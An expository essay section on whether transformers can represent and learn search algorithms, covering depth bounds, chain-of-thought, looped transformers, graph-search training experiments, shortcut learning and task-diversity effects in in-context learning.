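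Making the network wider doesn't remove the limit. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that a constant-depth transformer can solve every problem in TC⁰ if it has enough blank tokens to use as workspace. But Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that adding width or blank tokens can't take it beyond TC⁰ unless one of them grows faster than any fixed power of $n$.

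### Doubling the reach

A small increase in depth is much more effective. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that solves connectivity with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of the number of vertices. It keeps a table of which vertices can reach which others within a certain distance, and it doubles that distance again and again. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ be true if a path of at most $2^\ell$ steps leads from $i$ to $j$. Then

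$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{for some } k,\; B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j).$$

For example, take nine vertices in a row, each with an edge to the next. At the start, the table contains only single steps.

| Doublings | Distance covered | Farthest vertex known to be reachable from 1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 2 | edge in the input |
| 1 | 2 steps | 3 | 1 reaches 2, and 2 reaches 3 |
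| 2 | 4 steps | 5 | 1 reaches 3, and 3 reaches 5 |
| 3 | 8 steps | 9 | 1 reaches 5, and 5 reaches 9 |

This works because the network updates every pair of vertices at once. The last row depends on 5 reaching 9, which the network computed during the second doubling, at the same time as it computed that 1 reaches 5.

The transformer has a token for each pair $(i,j)$ and a blank token for each triple $(i,k,j)$. In one layer, each triple looks up its two pairs and checks whether both are true. In the next, each pair checks whether any of its triples found both pairs true. A doubling therefore takes two layers. With 17 layers of preparation and a final layer that looks up the answer, the transformer needs $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers for $n$ vertices.

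By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 128 vertices and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. Merrill and Sabharwal say that 80 layers make the size practically unbounded, but this is true only if depth is the only limit. The construction needs $n^3$ blank tokens, which is about two million for 128 vertices and $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion. It also uses some attention heads that can attend to later tokens, which ordinary language models don't have.

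Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing transformers with networks of computers. In their model, each computer holds a small part of the data and exchanges messages with the others in rounds. A transformer can simulate $R$ rounds with $R + 1$ layers, so depth proportional to $\log D$ is enough to find which vertices in a graph are connected, where $D$ is the longest distance between any two connected vertices. The width needs to grow only as a small power of the input length.

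They also showed that transformers of limited width probably can't do this with much less depth. The result assumes the conjecture that the computers need about $\log N$ rounds to tell a single ring of $N$ vertices from two rings of half the size. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) extends both results to a broad class of graph problems that computers can solve in parallel.

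The doubling relies on attention between distant positions, so a network that passes information only between neighbouring cells of a maze can't use this shortcut.

Training experiments match the predicted depths on two simpler tasks. Sanford and colleagues used a task in which each letter in a sequence leads back to an earlier one, and the network must follow $k$ of these links in a row. They proved that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough. In their experiments, trained transformers with four layers could follow four links, those with five could follow eight, and those with six could follow 16. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to keep track of five objects through a long series of rearrangements. Each doubling of the length that the networks could handle required about 4.8 more layers, while doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven rearrangements.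 So gradient descent can find solutions that need roughly no more depth than the theory predicts. But both tasks involve following a single chain, with no branches to choose between, so they don't test whether gradient descent finds a search algorithm.

The doubling procedure may not be a search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. It tries every vertex as a possible midpoint, but it builds the same table whatever the target is, and the network uses the target only when the last layer looks up the answer. The table alone is more like a world model. If another layer used the table to pick, from the possible next moves, one from which a path leads to the target, the network would be comparing options against a goal and so would meet the definition.

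### Searching in writing

A model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers can get past the limit without extra layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can simulate one step of a Turing machine with each token it writes.

For each step, a token records only the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. To find the machine's current position, an attention head averages the moves so far. After moves of +1, +1 and −1, the average is 1/3, which over three steps puts the machine one cell to the right of where it started. Another head finds the latest token written at that position, which gives the symbol now on the tape. The transformer then applies the machine's transition table and writes the next token. Because the memory is in the text, the network doesn't need numbers of unlimited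 precision.

What the model can solve depends on how much it writes:

| Tokens written for an input of length $n$ | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | at most TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | at most TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $n$ | includes everything a finite automaton can do |
| Up to any fixed power of $n$ | exactly P |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The results for longer texts assume idealised attention and a slightly modified rescaling of the numbers between layers.

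A transformer can solve graph connectivity by depth-first search using about $n^2$ tokens. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) shows that two layers are enough for a transformer that writes out the search directly, one vertex at a time.

Suppose that in the row of nine vertices, a dead end leads from 3 to A and then to B. A depth-first search that takes the wrong turning would write 13 tokens, each of which depends on the ones before: 1, 2, 3, A, B, A, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. The doubling procedure needs only three rounds to find that 1 reaches 9, but with 11 vertices it updates 121 pairs and checks 1,331 triples in every round. The written search does much less work in total but takes more steps in sequence. It also leaves a record people can read, while the table of reachable vertices exists only in the network's internal numbers.

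Extra depth can sometimes replace a long chain of thought. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer must write at least $k$ tokens to follow $k$ links unless it is very large, whereas a deeper one can do it in about $\log_2 k$ layers without writing any. But some problems seem to offer no such shortcut, such as computing the output of a Boolean circuit, where each gate may depend on the output of the one before. Under a standard conjecture, logarithmic depth isn't enough for this problem, while a long enough chain of thought is.

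### Layers in a loop

A third way to get more steps is to feed the output of the last layer back into the first. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Giannou, Rajput and colleagues worked out weights that make a looped transformer behave like a simple computer. Its input contains a program, a memory and a scratchpad for intermediate results.

The computer has only one instruction, which subtracts one number in memory from another, stores the result and jumps to a given line of the program if that result is zero or less. Any program can be rewritten as a sequence of such instructions. On each trip through the loop, the transformer copies the current instruction to the scratchpad, fetches the two numbers, subtracts them, stores the result and determines the next line. This takes nine layers, however long the program is. If a breadth-first search took 50,000 instructions,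 the same nine layers would run 50,000 times, whereas a network without a loop would need 450,000 layers.

Giannou and colleagues also built 13-layer looped transformers that run other algorithms, including one that trains a small neural network by gradient descent. A transformer's weights can therefore encode an optimiser.

The weights of the one-instruction computer, however, contain only the machinery for running programs, and a user has to supply the search in the input. Merrill and Sabharwal's doubling construction puts the algorithm itself in the weights. It also works as a loop that repeats its two doubling layers, so it needs only 20 different layers for a graph of any size. This matters for the argument from compression, because a search is a short solution only if the network can store its steps once and reuse them.

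### From existence to training

Universal approximation guarantees only that some network, perhaps one too large to build, gives the right outputs on a bounded set of inputs. These constructions give an algorithm of known size that is also correct on inputs nobody has listed. A 32-layer transformer can answer correctly for all $2^{16{,}256}$ ways to place directed edges between 128 vertices, which are too many to store in a table. The claim that a network can represent a search procedure is therefore well supported for problems like this one.

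The support is weaker when the input doesn't list all the options. A chess position is a short input, but with about 30 legal moves at each turn, there are about 24 million ways to play the next five turns. The doubling procedure needs a token for every pair of vertices, so it can't cover a tree of that size. A network would have to generate positions as it searched and skip most of them, and none of these theorems shows how well it could choose which to examine.

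Turing completeness also gives search no advantage over heuristics. A network that can run any program can run a wall-following program as easily as a breadth-first search, and the theorems don't show which one training would produce.

Gradient descent may also have trouble reaching the weights in a construction. To copy an item from memory with ordinary attention, Giannou and colleagues need attention split almost exactly in half between the scratchpad and the item's position, with almost none anywhere else, and it has to become sharper as the input gets longer. If a search works only with finely tuned weights, those weights take up little of weight space, and gradient descent is less likely to reach them. Giannou and colleagues caution that their way of choosing weights has nothing in common with how real language models are trained.

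Merrill and Sabharwal likewise note that their constructions don't show that training will succeed. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports a version of the doubling procedure inside small trained transformers, which is direct evidence that training can produce it. The transformers learned it only from carefully chosen examples, and had increasing difficulty as the graphs grew.

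## Whether gradient descent finds search on graph problems

Training may not find a search algorithm even if the network can represent one and would benefit from it. Hubinger and colleagues call this difficulty reachability. If part of a search algorithm brings no benefit on its own, gradient descent has no steady path of improvement to the whole algorithm. The problem is less serious when the training method is better at escaping dead ends.

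Finding routes in graphs is a good test of whether gradient descent finds search. Transformers of modest depth can represent the solution by doubling the distance they cover every few layers, so if one fails to learn it, the likely cause is training rather than the architecture. Researchers can also generate as many examples as they like.

### Parity, where partial solutions earn nothing

The clearest example of a function that networks can represent but not learn involves no search. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network to report whether a secret, randomly chosen subset of its $d$ input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The network had one hidden layer of $10d$ units, more than enough to represent the correct function for any subset. As $d$ grew, accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell, and at around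 30 bits the network did no better than guessing.

A network scores better than chance only once it has identified every bit in the secret subset. If the subset contains 15 bits and the network has identified 14, the missing bit flips the answer on half of all inputs, so the network is right exactly half the time.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned this into a theorem about the gradient. Let $F_h$ be the average loss when the correct function is $h$, and let $H$ be the set of all $2^d$ parity functions. If $h$ is drawn at random from $H$, then at any setting of the weights $w$,

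$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla F_h(w) - \mathbb{E}\,\nabla F_{h'}(w)\big\|^2 \le \frac{G(w)^2}{2^d},$$

where $h'$ is another random draw from $H$ and $G(w)$ bounds how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights. The left-hand side measures how much the gradient depends on which subset is the secret one. With 30 bits, the typical difference is at most $G(w)/32{,}768$, so the gradient points in almost the same direction whatever the right answer is. The bound holds for every architecture, and a deeper or wider network doesn't avoid it.

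Networks can still learn the parity of the whole input, since there is no subset to find and the answer depends only on the number of ones. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent can even learn secret parities in a reasonable time if it uses small enough batches and starts from carefully prepared weights. These weights don't depend on the secret, but they are nothing like the usual random ones.

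Help with the intermediate steps also makes a large difference. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network to look at $k$ pictures, each containing a sloping line, and decide whether an odd number of the lines sloped downwards. One version of the training used only the final answer, while a second also used the direction of each line's slope. The second did far better after 2,500 steps than the first did after 20,000. The gap widened quickly as $k$ grew, until training on the final answer alone made no progress.

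### One ring or two

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reports the same kind of difficulty in a route-finding problem. The network receives a shuffled list of edges and two marked vertices, and must determine whether a route connects the pair. In half of the examples, the edges form one ring of $2n$ vertices with the marked vertices on opposite sides. In the other half, they form two rings of $n$ vertices with one marked vertex in each.

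With $n = 7$, any six edges look the same in both cases, because it takes at least seven to form a ring. Counting the edges at each vertex doesn't help either, since every vertex has the same number. A network that has learned to combine six edges correctly therefore has no advantage over one that guesses.

Abbe and colleagues measure this property with what they call the globality degree. It is the smallest number $k$ for which some set $S$ of $k$ input tokens satisfies

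$$I\big(X[S],\, \hat P_X;\, Y\big) \ge n^{-c}$$

for some constant $c$. Here $X[S]$ is the content of those tokens, $\hat P_X$ is a count of how often each token occurs in the whole input, $Y$ is the correct answer, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much the first two reveal about the third. In words, it is how many tokens a network must consider together before it gets a usable hint. For the ring problem it is at least $n$.

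They conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance only if the globality degree stays constant as the problem grows. They proved this for a variant in which the graph is either one ring or three, under idealised assumptions about training. In their experiments, a transformer with 10 million parameters failed on rings of seven or more nodes within 100,000 training steps. Models with 25 and 85 million parameters also needed steeply increasing amounts of training as $n$ grew.

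Two changes to the training data removed the barrier. One was to include easier problems. When Abbe and colleagues mixed rings of every size from two to seven, the network learned the sizes in order and began to beat chance on size seven within 30,000 steps. Training on the small rings provided the steady improvement that reachability requires.

The other was to train the network to write out the route, one vertex at a time, before answering. Each step then needs only a few tokens, and transformers learned the task easily. But the network has to see the correct steps in training. Abbe and colleagues proved, for the same variant of the problem, that giving it room to write doesn't help if training scores only the final answer. Even with correct steps to learn from, one network trained on routes of six steps failed on routes of 12, until the researchers changed the set-up so that each new step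 depended only on the graph and the current position.

### Training a transformer to choose the next step

In the ring problem, the network only has to decide whether a route exists. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* describes a closer test of search, in which the network receives a directed graph without cycles, a start and a goal, and must name the next vertex on a route to the goal.

The paper measures difficulty by look-ahead, the number of steps the network must search from the start before it can tell which branch is right. If $P$ is the route to the goal and the $S_i$ are the other branches from the start, the look-ahead is

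$$L = \min\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\}.$$

Suppose the goal is five steps away but every other branch ends after two. The look-ahead is two steps, because all the wrong branches have ended by then.

The researchers trained three networks on different kinds of graph:

- Naive graphs come from a simple random process. They usually have a look-ahead of one or two, and a look-ahead above six almost never occurs.
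- Star graphs have the start at the centre and the goal at the end of one of several arms, with the number and length of the arms varying.
- Balanced graphs have look-aheads spread evenly from 1 to 20. The process that builds them also blocks shortcuts. For example, it adds a chain of vertices leading into the start, so that the start isn't recognisable as the only vertex with no incoming edge, and it adds extra links so that the number of edges at a vertex gives little away.

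Each network had six layers and trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 vertices. The network trained on naive graphs had low accuracy at larger look-aheads, even at a look-ahead of five, which occurred in its training data. The network trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naive ones. The network trained on balanced graphs was almost perfect on all three kinds.

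To find out how this last network worked, the researchers altered its attention weights one at a time, recorded which changes affected the answer, and traced each important operation to the parts of the input it depended on. In almost every example they found path-merging, a version of the doubling procedure in which each layer merges overlapping sets of reachable vertices. They found no sign of it in an untrained network. Since the trained network also uses the goal to choose a move, it can reasonably be called an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

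The learned algorithm was less general than the theoretical doubling procedure. A network trained on look-aheads up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but nothing beyond, although six layers of perfect doubling would reach much farther. The trained networks often merged smaller sets than they could have. Six layers were already more than the training problems needed, so gradient descent stopped improving the search once it was good enough for the training data.

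For each graph size, the researchers trained 14 eight-layer networks from different random starts, with 236 million examples. The share of networks that learned the task shrank towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, bigger networks reached a mediocre partial solution sooner, but they didn't need consistently less training to get from there to the full one. Reachability is poor here, in that some runs find the full solution but nothing in the partial solution leads steadily towards it.

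Training networks to write out the search step by step helped only in part. The researchers trained networks to continue a depth-first search, given the graph and the vertices visited so far. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, whereas answering at once requires more layers as the look-ahead grows. But larger graphs still made learning harder, and bigger networks needed fewer examples but more total computation. Larger graphs also made learning harder when each step was split into choosing a visited vertex and then choosing one of its neighbours.

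These were very small networks, trained from scratch on a single task. The paper's suggestion that future transformers won't learn to search by standard training goes well beyond this evidence. It is also hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5's success on Rodríguez Salgado's mazes when the model could write out its reasoning.

### When a shortcut is easier to learn

On many graph problems, partial solutions do lower the loss, but the easiest gains come from rules that don't involve finding routes. Abbe and colleagues trained a network on random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 directed edges, and it reached about 80% accuracy at predicting whether a route led from one vertex to another. They then tested it on graphs made of rings, where even a two-step search would have given the answer. The network predicted "connected" every time and was right half the time.

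The network had apparently learned to answer "not connected" only if no edge left the first vertex or no edge entered the second. That rule alone is about 82% accurate on the random graphs. It requires two quick checks, and learning either one immediately improves the score.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, explain when training produces such a rule. They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 vertices to predict which pairs of vertices were connected. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten vertices. They could have represented the correct solution. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can handle routes of up to $3^L$ steps. For two layers the limit is nine steps, which is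 the length of the longest route in these chains.

In their analysis, training strengthens two mechanisms at once. One combines edges into longer routes, and the other predicts a connection between any two vertices that both have many edges. On graphs where no connected pair is more than $3^L$ steps apart, the first mechanism finds every connection, and the second reduces accuracy whenever it predicts a connection between two separate parts of a graph. But if a connected pair is further apart than that, combining edges can't reveal the connection. Only the second mechanism can then lower the loss, so training strengthens it.

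Removing the hardest graphs from the training data fixed the problem. Two-layer transformers trained only on routes of up to nine steps then solved the separate chains. Training still worked when the data included a few graphs with longer routes, but it could fail if the data was too easy. One-layer networks can handle routes of three steps, but they didn't learn to when their training graphs had no routes longer than two.

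Logic puzzles show how hard it can be to remove every shortcut. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) gave the language model BERT a list of facts, a list of rules such as "if smart and cautious, sad", and a statement to prove. They set the weights of a 12-layer BERT by hand so that each layer after the first applied all the rules once. This version solved every puzzle that needed at most ten steps.

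They then trained BERT on puzzles from two random generators. The first generated the rules and then derived which statements followed. The second assigned true or false to each statement and then generated rules to fit. Either generator could produce any puzzle in the set. The table gives percentage accuracy by the number of steps a puzzle requires.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
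|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Truth first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Truth first | Truth first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Truth first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Truth first, modified | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

A model that applied the rules correctly would do equally well in every row. BERT had instead learned statistical clues that differed between the generators. Training on both generators didn't fix this, since a small change to one of them reduced accuracy on the longest puzzles to barely above chance.

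Some of these clues follow from logic itself. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so a puzzle with more rules is more likely to have the answer "true". Zhang and colleagues could adjust their data to remove this clue, but they argue there are countless others, many far more complicated.

A shortcut can also come from the way training presents the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained networks to write the whole route from the centre of a star graph to a goal at the end of one arm. In standard language-model training, the network predicts each token after seeing the correct tokens before it. Once it has seen the first vertex of the right arm, it can predict each later vertex by following the only edge that leads onwards. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting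 to its trainer's involuntary cues.

The cheat leaves only the first step to learn, and that step requires following each arm to its end. Both a transformer and Mamba, a network of a different design, failed to learn it, even on new graphs of the kind they had trained on. Yet the problem is easy to solve backwards, since only one path leads from the goal to the centre. Training the network to predict several tokens without seeing the correct ones in between solved the problem in some settings, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that this did not work consistently.

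The network trained on star graphs in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* got further, although it also had to find the first step. One likely reason is that its training graphs had arms of many lengths, so the short arms could serve as easy cases, as the small rings did for Abbe and colleagues.

Some shortcuts give correct answers. According to Ma and Sojoudi, Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that transformers with few layers can simulate finite automata, which read their input one symbol at a time, without going through every step. To tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, for example, a network can count them all at once. So a network that solves a problem perfectly may not be using the obvious step-by-step procedure.

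### Learning to write out a depth-first search

The strongest theoretical evidence that gradient descent can learn to search comes from Ma and Sojoudi, who published computer-checked proofs in November 2026. Their transformer writes out a depth-first search of a directed graph with $N$ vertices, including every step back from a dead end.

They first asked how many layers this takes. They measured the size of a layer as the number of attention heads times their width times the precision of the numbers, which is roughly how many bits the layer can deliver to one position. On graphs with $N$ vertices and many edges, a one-layer transformer needs a size of at least order $N^2$, while a two-layer transformer needs only order $N \log N$. Doubling the number of vertices therefore quadruples the requirement for one layer but only slightly more than doubles it for two.

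The difference arises because the input lists each edge as two separate tokens, its source and its target. To find where it can go next, the network needs the targets of edges that begin at the current vertex. In a two-layer network, the first layer copies each source next to its target, and the second looks up the current vertex among the sources. A single layer has to send the last position enough information to cover every edge that might matter. The proof compares this to a game in which one player holds a long list of bits and sends a single message to another, who then has to report one bit from the list. The sender doesn't know which bit the other player will have to report, so the message has to be about as long as the whole list.

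The second layer has two attention heads. One raises the score of every vertex that the current one has an edge to and lowers the score of every vertex already visited. The other raises the score of the vertex the search came from by a smaller amount. The network picks the vertex with the highest score, so it backtracks only when the current vertex has no edge to an unvisited one. Each forward pass applies a fixed rule, and the search exists only in the written sequence as a whole.

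Extra layers let the network check ahead before each move. Ma and Sojoudi constructed a transformer with $k \ge 3$ layers that prefers any unvisited neighbour on a route to the goal, provided the goal is at most

$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps from the current vertex. That is two steps for three layers, nine for six and 129 for ten. It checks only whether the goal is in range, so it may not choose the shortest route. This deeper network is a construction, and they didn't train it.

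They did analyse training for the two-layer network, using gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Every training example was a short chain leading to a hub with several dead ends, and the examples differed only in the names of the vertices. In each one, the search visited every dead end in turn, returning to the hub each time, and finally went back up the chain without finding the goal.

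From this one shape, the network learned to search every graph with $N$ vertices, including graphs with cycles. Ma and Sojoudi proved that after training for a time $t$, the worst loss over all graphs and all valid partial searches is at most a constant times

$$t^{-(N-1)/N}.$$

For $N = 16$, ten times as much training divides this bound by about 8.7. With enough training, the network got every step right in a test of 64,325 steps from searches of 300 random graphs.

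However, training had to find only a small part of the algorithm. Ma and Sojoudi set the first layer by hand, along with the part of the second that adds and subtracts points. Training adjusted only where the second layer's two heads directed their attention, and from the symmetrical starting point in the proof, eight numbers describe everything that changes. If all the trainable weights begin exactly equal, the head for going back may never become active. The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent can tune a nearly complete search so that it works on all graphs of a given size, but not that gradient descent would put the parts together from a random start.

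### How far ordinary data meet the conditions

In these studies, networks trained by gradient descent learned to search when the data made shortcuts useless or showed the steps of the search. Including easy problems alongside hard ones also helped. In every case, researchers arranged the data to encourage search by spreading the look-aheads evenly, removing graphs that were too hard or writing out correct searches for the network to copy.

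Showing the steps worked better in some studies than in others, probably because the tasks differed. Each vertex in Abbe and colleagues' rings has only one way onwards, so the network just has to follow a chain. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, the network had to choose between branches and go back from dead ends, and learning became harder as the graphs grew. Ma and Sojoudi's network also handled branches, but most of its machinery was built in before training.

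The network trained on naive graphs saw hundreds of millions of examples but didn't learn to look far ahead. Most of the graphs were different from one another, but a search of one or two steps was enough for nearly all of them. In the toy model of varied tasks, $N$ counts instances that need completely different policies, so the effective $N$ here was small. More examples from the same source would mostly have been easy too.

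Ordinary data probably have similar weaknesses. Problems that require looking many steps ahead may be rare, as they are among random graphs. Some problems will be too hard for the network to solve properly, and if these are common, training will reward rough guesses, as it did in Ye and colleagues' experiments. Ordinary text also probably contains at least as many statistical clues as Zhang and colleagues' artificial puzzles.

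But ordinary data also have advantages. They mix easy and hard problems without anyone planning it, and such a mix was enough to get training started on the rings. Text written by people also includes worked solutions to many problems, although a textbook proof or a published chess analysis usually leaves out most of the dead ends its writer explored. None of these experiments trained a network on ordinary text, so they can't show whether the advantages outweigh the weaknesses. GPT-5.5's written maze solutions show that large-scale training can produce a working search, but not how much of that skill came from examples of searching in the training data.

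## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks

The toy model of varied tasks predicts that a general procedure will overtake tuned responses once the training data contain enough different tasks. The most direct test is to change the number of tasks and keep everything else the same. This is hard with ordinary text, because it is unclear what counts as one task. It is easy in small experiments on in-context learning, a network's ability to work out a new task from examples in its input without any change to its weights.

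### A memory of tasks and a general method

Many of these experiments use linear regression. The network receives several examples, each a pair $(x, y)$, and then a new $x$ whose $y$ it has to predict. Each $x$ is a list of $D$ numbers, and

$$y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}.$$

The list $w$ is the task. It is the same for every example in one input but usually changes between inputs, and the network never receives it directly.

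If the training data keep reusing the same $M$ tasks, $w_1, \dots, w_M$, a network can predict well by storing them all. It checks how well each stored task fits the examples and takes an average in which better fits count for more:

$$\hat w_{\text{memory}} = \frac{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w_i}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_i = \sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise.

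Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, needs no stored tasks. It calculates

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the example inputs, $y$ is the list of their targets and $I$ is the identity matrix. This is the $w$ that minimises $\sum_j (y_j - w \cdot x_j)^2 + \sigma^2 \|w\|^2$, so it fits the examples closely while keeping the numbers in $w$ small.

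Suppose that each $x$ is a single number, the noise has a variance of 0.25, and training used only two tasks, with slopes of 1 and 3. A new task has a slope of 1.5, and the network is given the examples (1, 1.5) and (2, 3). A slope of 1 misses these points by 0.5 and 1, while a slope of 3 misses them by 1.5 and 3, so the memory puts almost all its weight on a slope of 1. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 7.5/5.25, or about 1.43. For $x = 4$, where the right answer is 6, the memory predicts 4 and ridge regression predicts 5.7. But on the training task with a slope of 1, the memory would be almost exactly right, while ridge regression would estimate a slope of 0.95.

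The memory has the lowest possible average loss on the training tasks, however many there are, because it rules out all other tasks. Ridge regression is the best method if $w$ can be any list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution.

### Where the switch happens

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured which of the two solutions a transformer learns. The tasks had eight dimensions, each input held up to 16 examples, and the main network had eight layers. The researchers trained it on 128 million inputs for each value of $M$ and tested it on old and new tasks.

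With up to about $2^6$ (64) training tasks, the network's performance closely matched the memory's. It was as good as possible on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more training tasks, the network moved towards ridge regression and soon did much better on new tasks than the memory could.

Raventós and colleagues report a much higher threshold, between $2^{14}$ (16,384) and $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks, at which the effect of extra training reverses. With $2^{10}$ to $2^{14}$ tasks, giving the network two or four times as many inputs per task made it less like ridge regression, and therefore worse at new tasks. Above the threshold, the same change made it more like ridge regression, even though it was only seeing the same limited set of tasks more often.

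Raventós and colleagues also checked whether the networks above the threshold just needed more training. A smaller, four-layer network had a lower threshold, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and four times as much training did not change that threshold. The networks might also have stored all the tasks in a blurred form. To test this, the researchers built a blurred memory of the tasks, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still beat it.

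The threshold rose slowly with the dimension of the problem, from roughly $2^{14}$ tasks in 8 dimensions to $2^{15}$ in 16 and $2^{16}$ in 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the whole space grows exponentially with the dimension, so the network can't have succeeded on new tasks just because similar ones were in its training data.

These results support the prediction that more varied training tasks favour a general procedure, but not Hubinger and colleagues' explanation for it. In their model, training selects the general procedure because it scores better on the training tasks. In these experiments, a method that had perfectly memorised the training tasks would have scored better on them than the general procedure at every value of $M$. Past the threshold, the network solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression, and its training loss stayed above the lowest possible value. Something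 about training other than the best achievable score must have selected the general method.

### The same pattern with pictures

The pattern also appears on a messier problem, which matters because linear regression has an unusually neat general solution. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made thousands of classification tasks from one set of handwritten digits. For each task they scrambled the pixels in a different fixed way and shuffled which label went with which digit. A transformer saw a sequence of scrambled pictures with their labels and had to label the next picture.

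As the number of tasks grew, the networks went through three phases. With few tasks, they recognised each task immediately and gained nothing from the examples. With more tasks, they used the examples to identify which training task they were facing, which helped only on those tasks. With at least $2^{13}$ (8,192) tasks, large enough networks also improved on new tasks with each example, even when the pictures were of clothing. After 99 examples, networks trained only on digits labelled 62% of new clothing pictures correctly, compared with 51% for a network trained by ordinary gradient descent on the same examples.

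The middle phase shows that a procedure can use the examples without being general. The memorised solution in the regression experiments is another case, since it uses the examples to determine how much weight each stored task gets.

### Why variety changes the outcome

The explanation may be that the network runs out of capacity, though storage alone is not clearly the limit. Judging by the usual proportions of its design, the main network of Raventós and colleagues should have had about 1.6 million weights, and 32,768 tasks with eight numbers each come to only 262,144 numbers. But the network also has to compare every stored task with the examples during a forward pass, and its feedforward layers had only about 4,000 hidden units in total, far fewer than one per task.

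Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, found a case in which limited capacity did not cause the switch from memorising to generalising. They gave a small transformer 100 random items, each with one of two labels, followed by a copy of one of them without its label. The network could store the labels of all $K$ items in the training set, or it could find the matching item in the input and copy its label. As $K$ increased, it switched from storing to copying at around $K = 10{,}000$, although the part of the network that stored labels could memorise 50,000 items if trained for long enough.

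Their explanation is a race between two parts of the network. The feedforward layers memorise labels, and this takes a time proportional to about $K^{0.7}$, so ten times as many items take five times as long. The attention layer learns to match and copy, and this takes a time proportional to the number of examples in the input, $n$, whatever the value of $K$. Attention learns only from the errors that the memory leaves, so if memorising finishes first, there is nothing left to drive it. The threshold is the value of $K$ at which the two times are equal:

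$$K^* \propto n^{1/0.7} \approx n^{1.43}.$$

When Nguyen and Reddy trained networks with different numbers of examples, they measured an exponent of 1.41.

The time it takes to learn copying also depends exponentially on the initial strength of attention, which is random. Near the threshold, about 250 runs from different random starts split into those that learned to copy fairly early and those that never did. Kirsch and colleagues found a similar split near their transition. Chance can therefore partly determine whether a network learns the general procedure, even when the data and architecture are the same.

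Another of Nguyen and Reddy's tests bears on reachability. If the labels in an input are random, the more common label is slightly more likely to be correct, and this clue pushes attention in a useful direction. They removed the clue by giving every input exactly 50 items with each label. Copying still worked as well as before, but far fewer networks learned it, and the threshold rose sharply. As with the rings and parities, a good solution was hard to find without an early partial reward.

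These experiments do not rule out capacity limits in other networks. The general procedure the networks learn is also simple, since it finds a match and copies its label. The experiments show that variety in training can favour a reusable rule, but that rule need not be a search.

### General solutions that fade

The preference for a general solution may not last. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on data where either memorising or learning from the examples in the context gave correct answers. In-context learning appeared first, but memorised answers often replaced it while the training loss kept falling. This happened in networks of various sizes and on several datasets.

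In Nguyen and Reddy's model, this happens because the network continues to memorise slowly after it has learned to copy. Once it can recall nearly all the labels, copying no longer reduces the loss much, and a penalty on large weights gradually removes the network's ability to copy. They reproduced the effect by penalising the attention weights more heavily than the others. Without a penalty on those weights, their model predicts that copying will survive.

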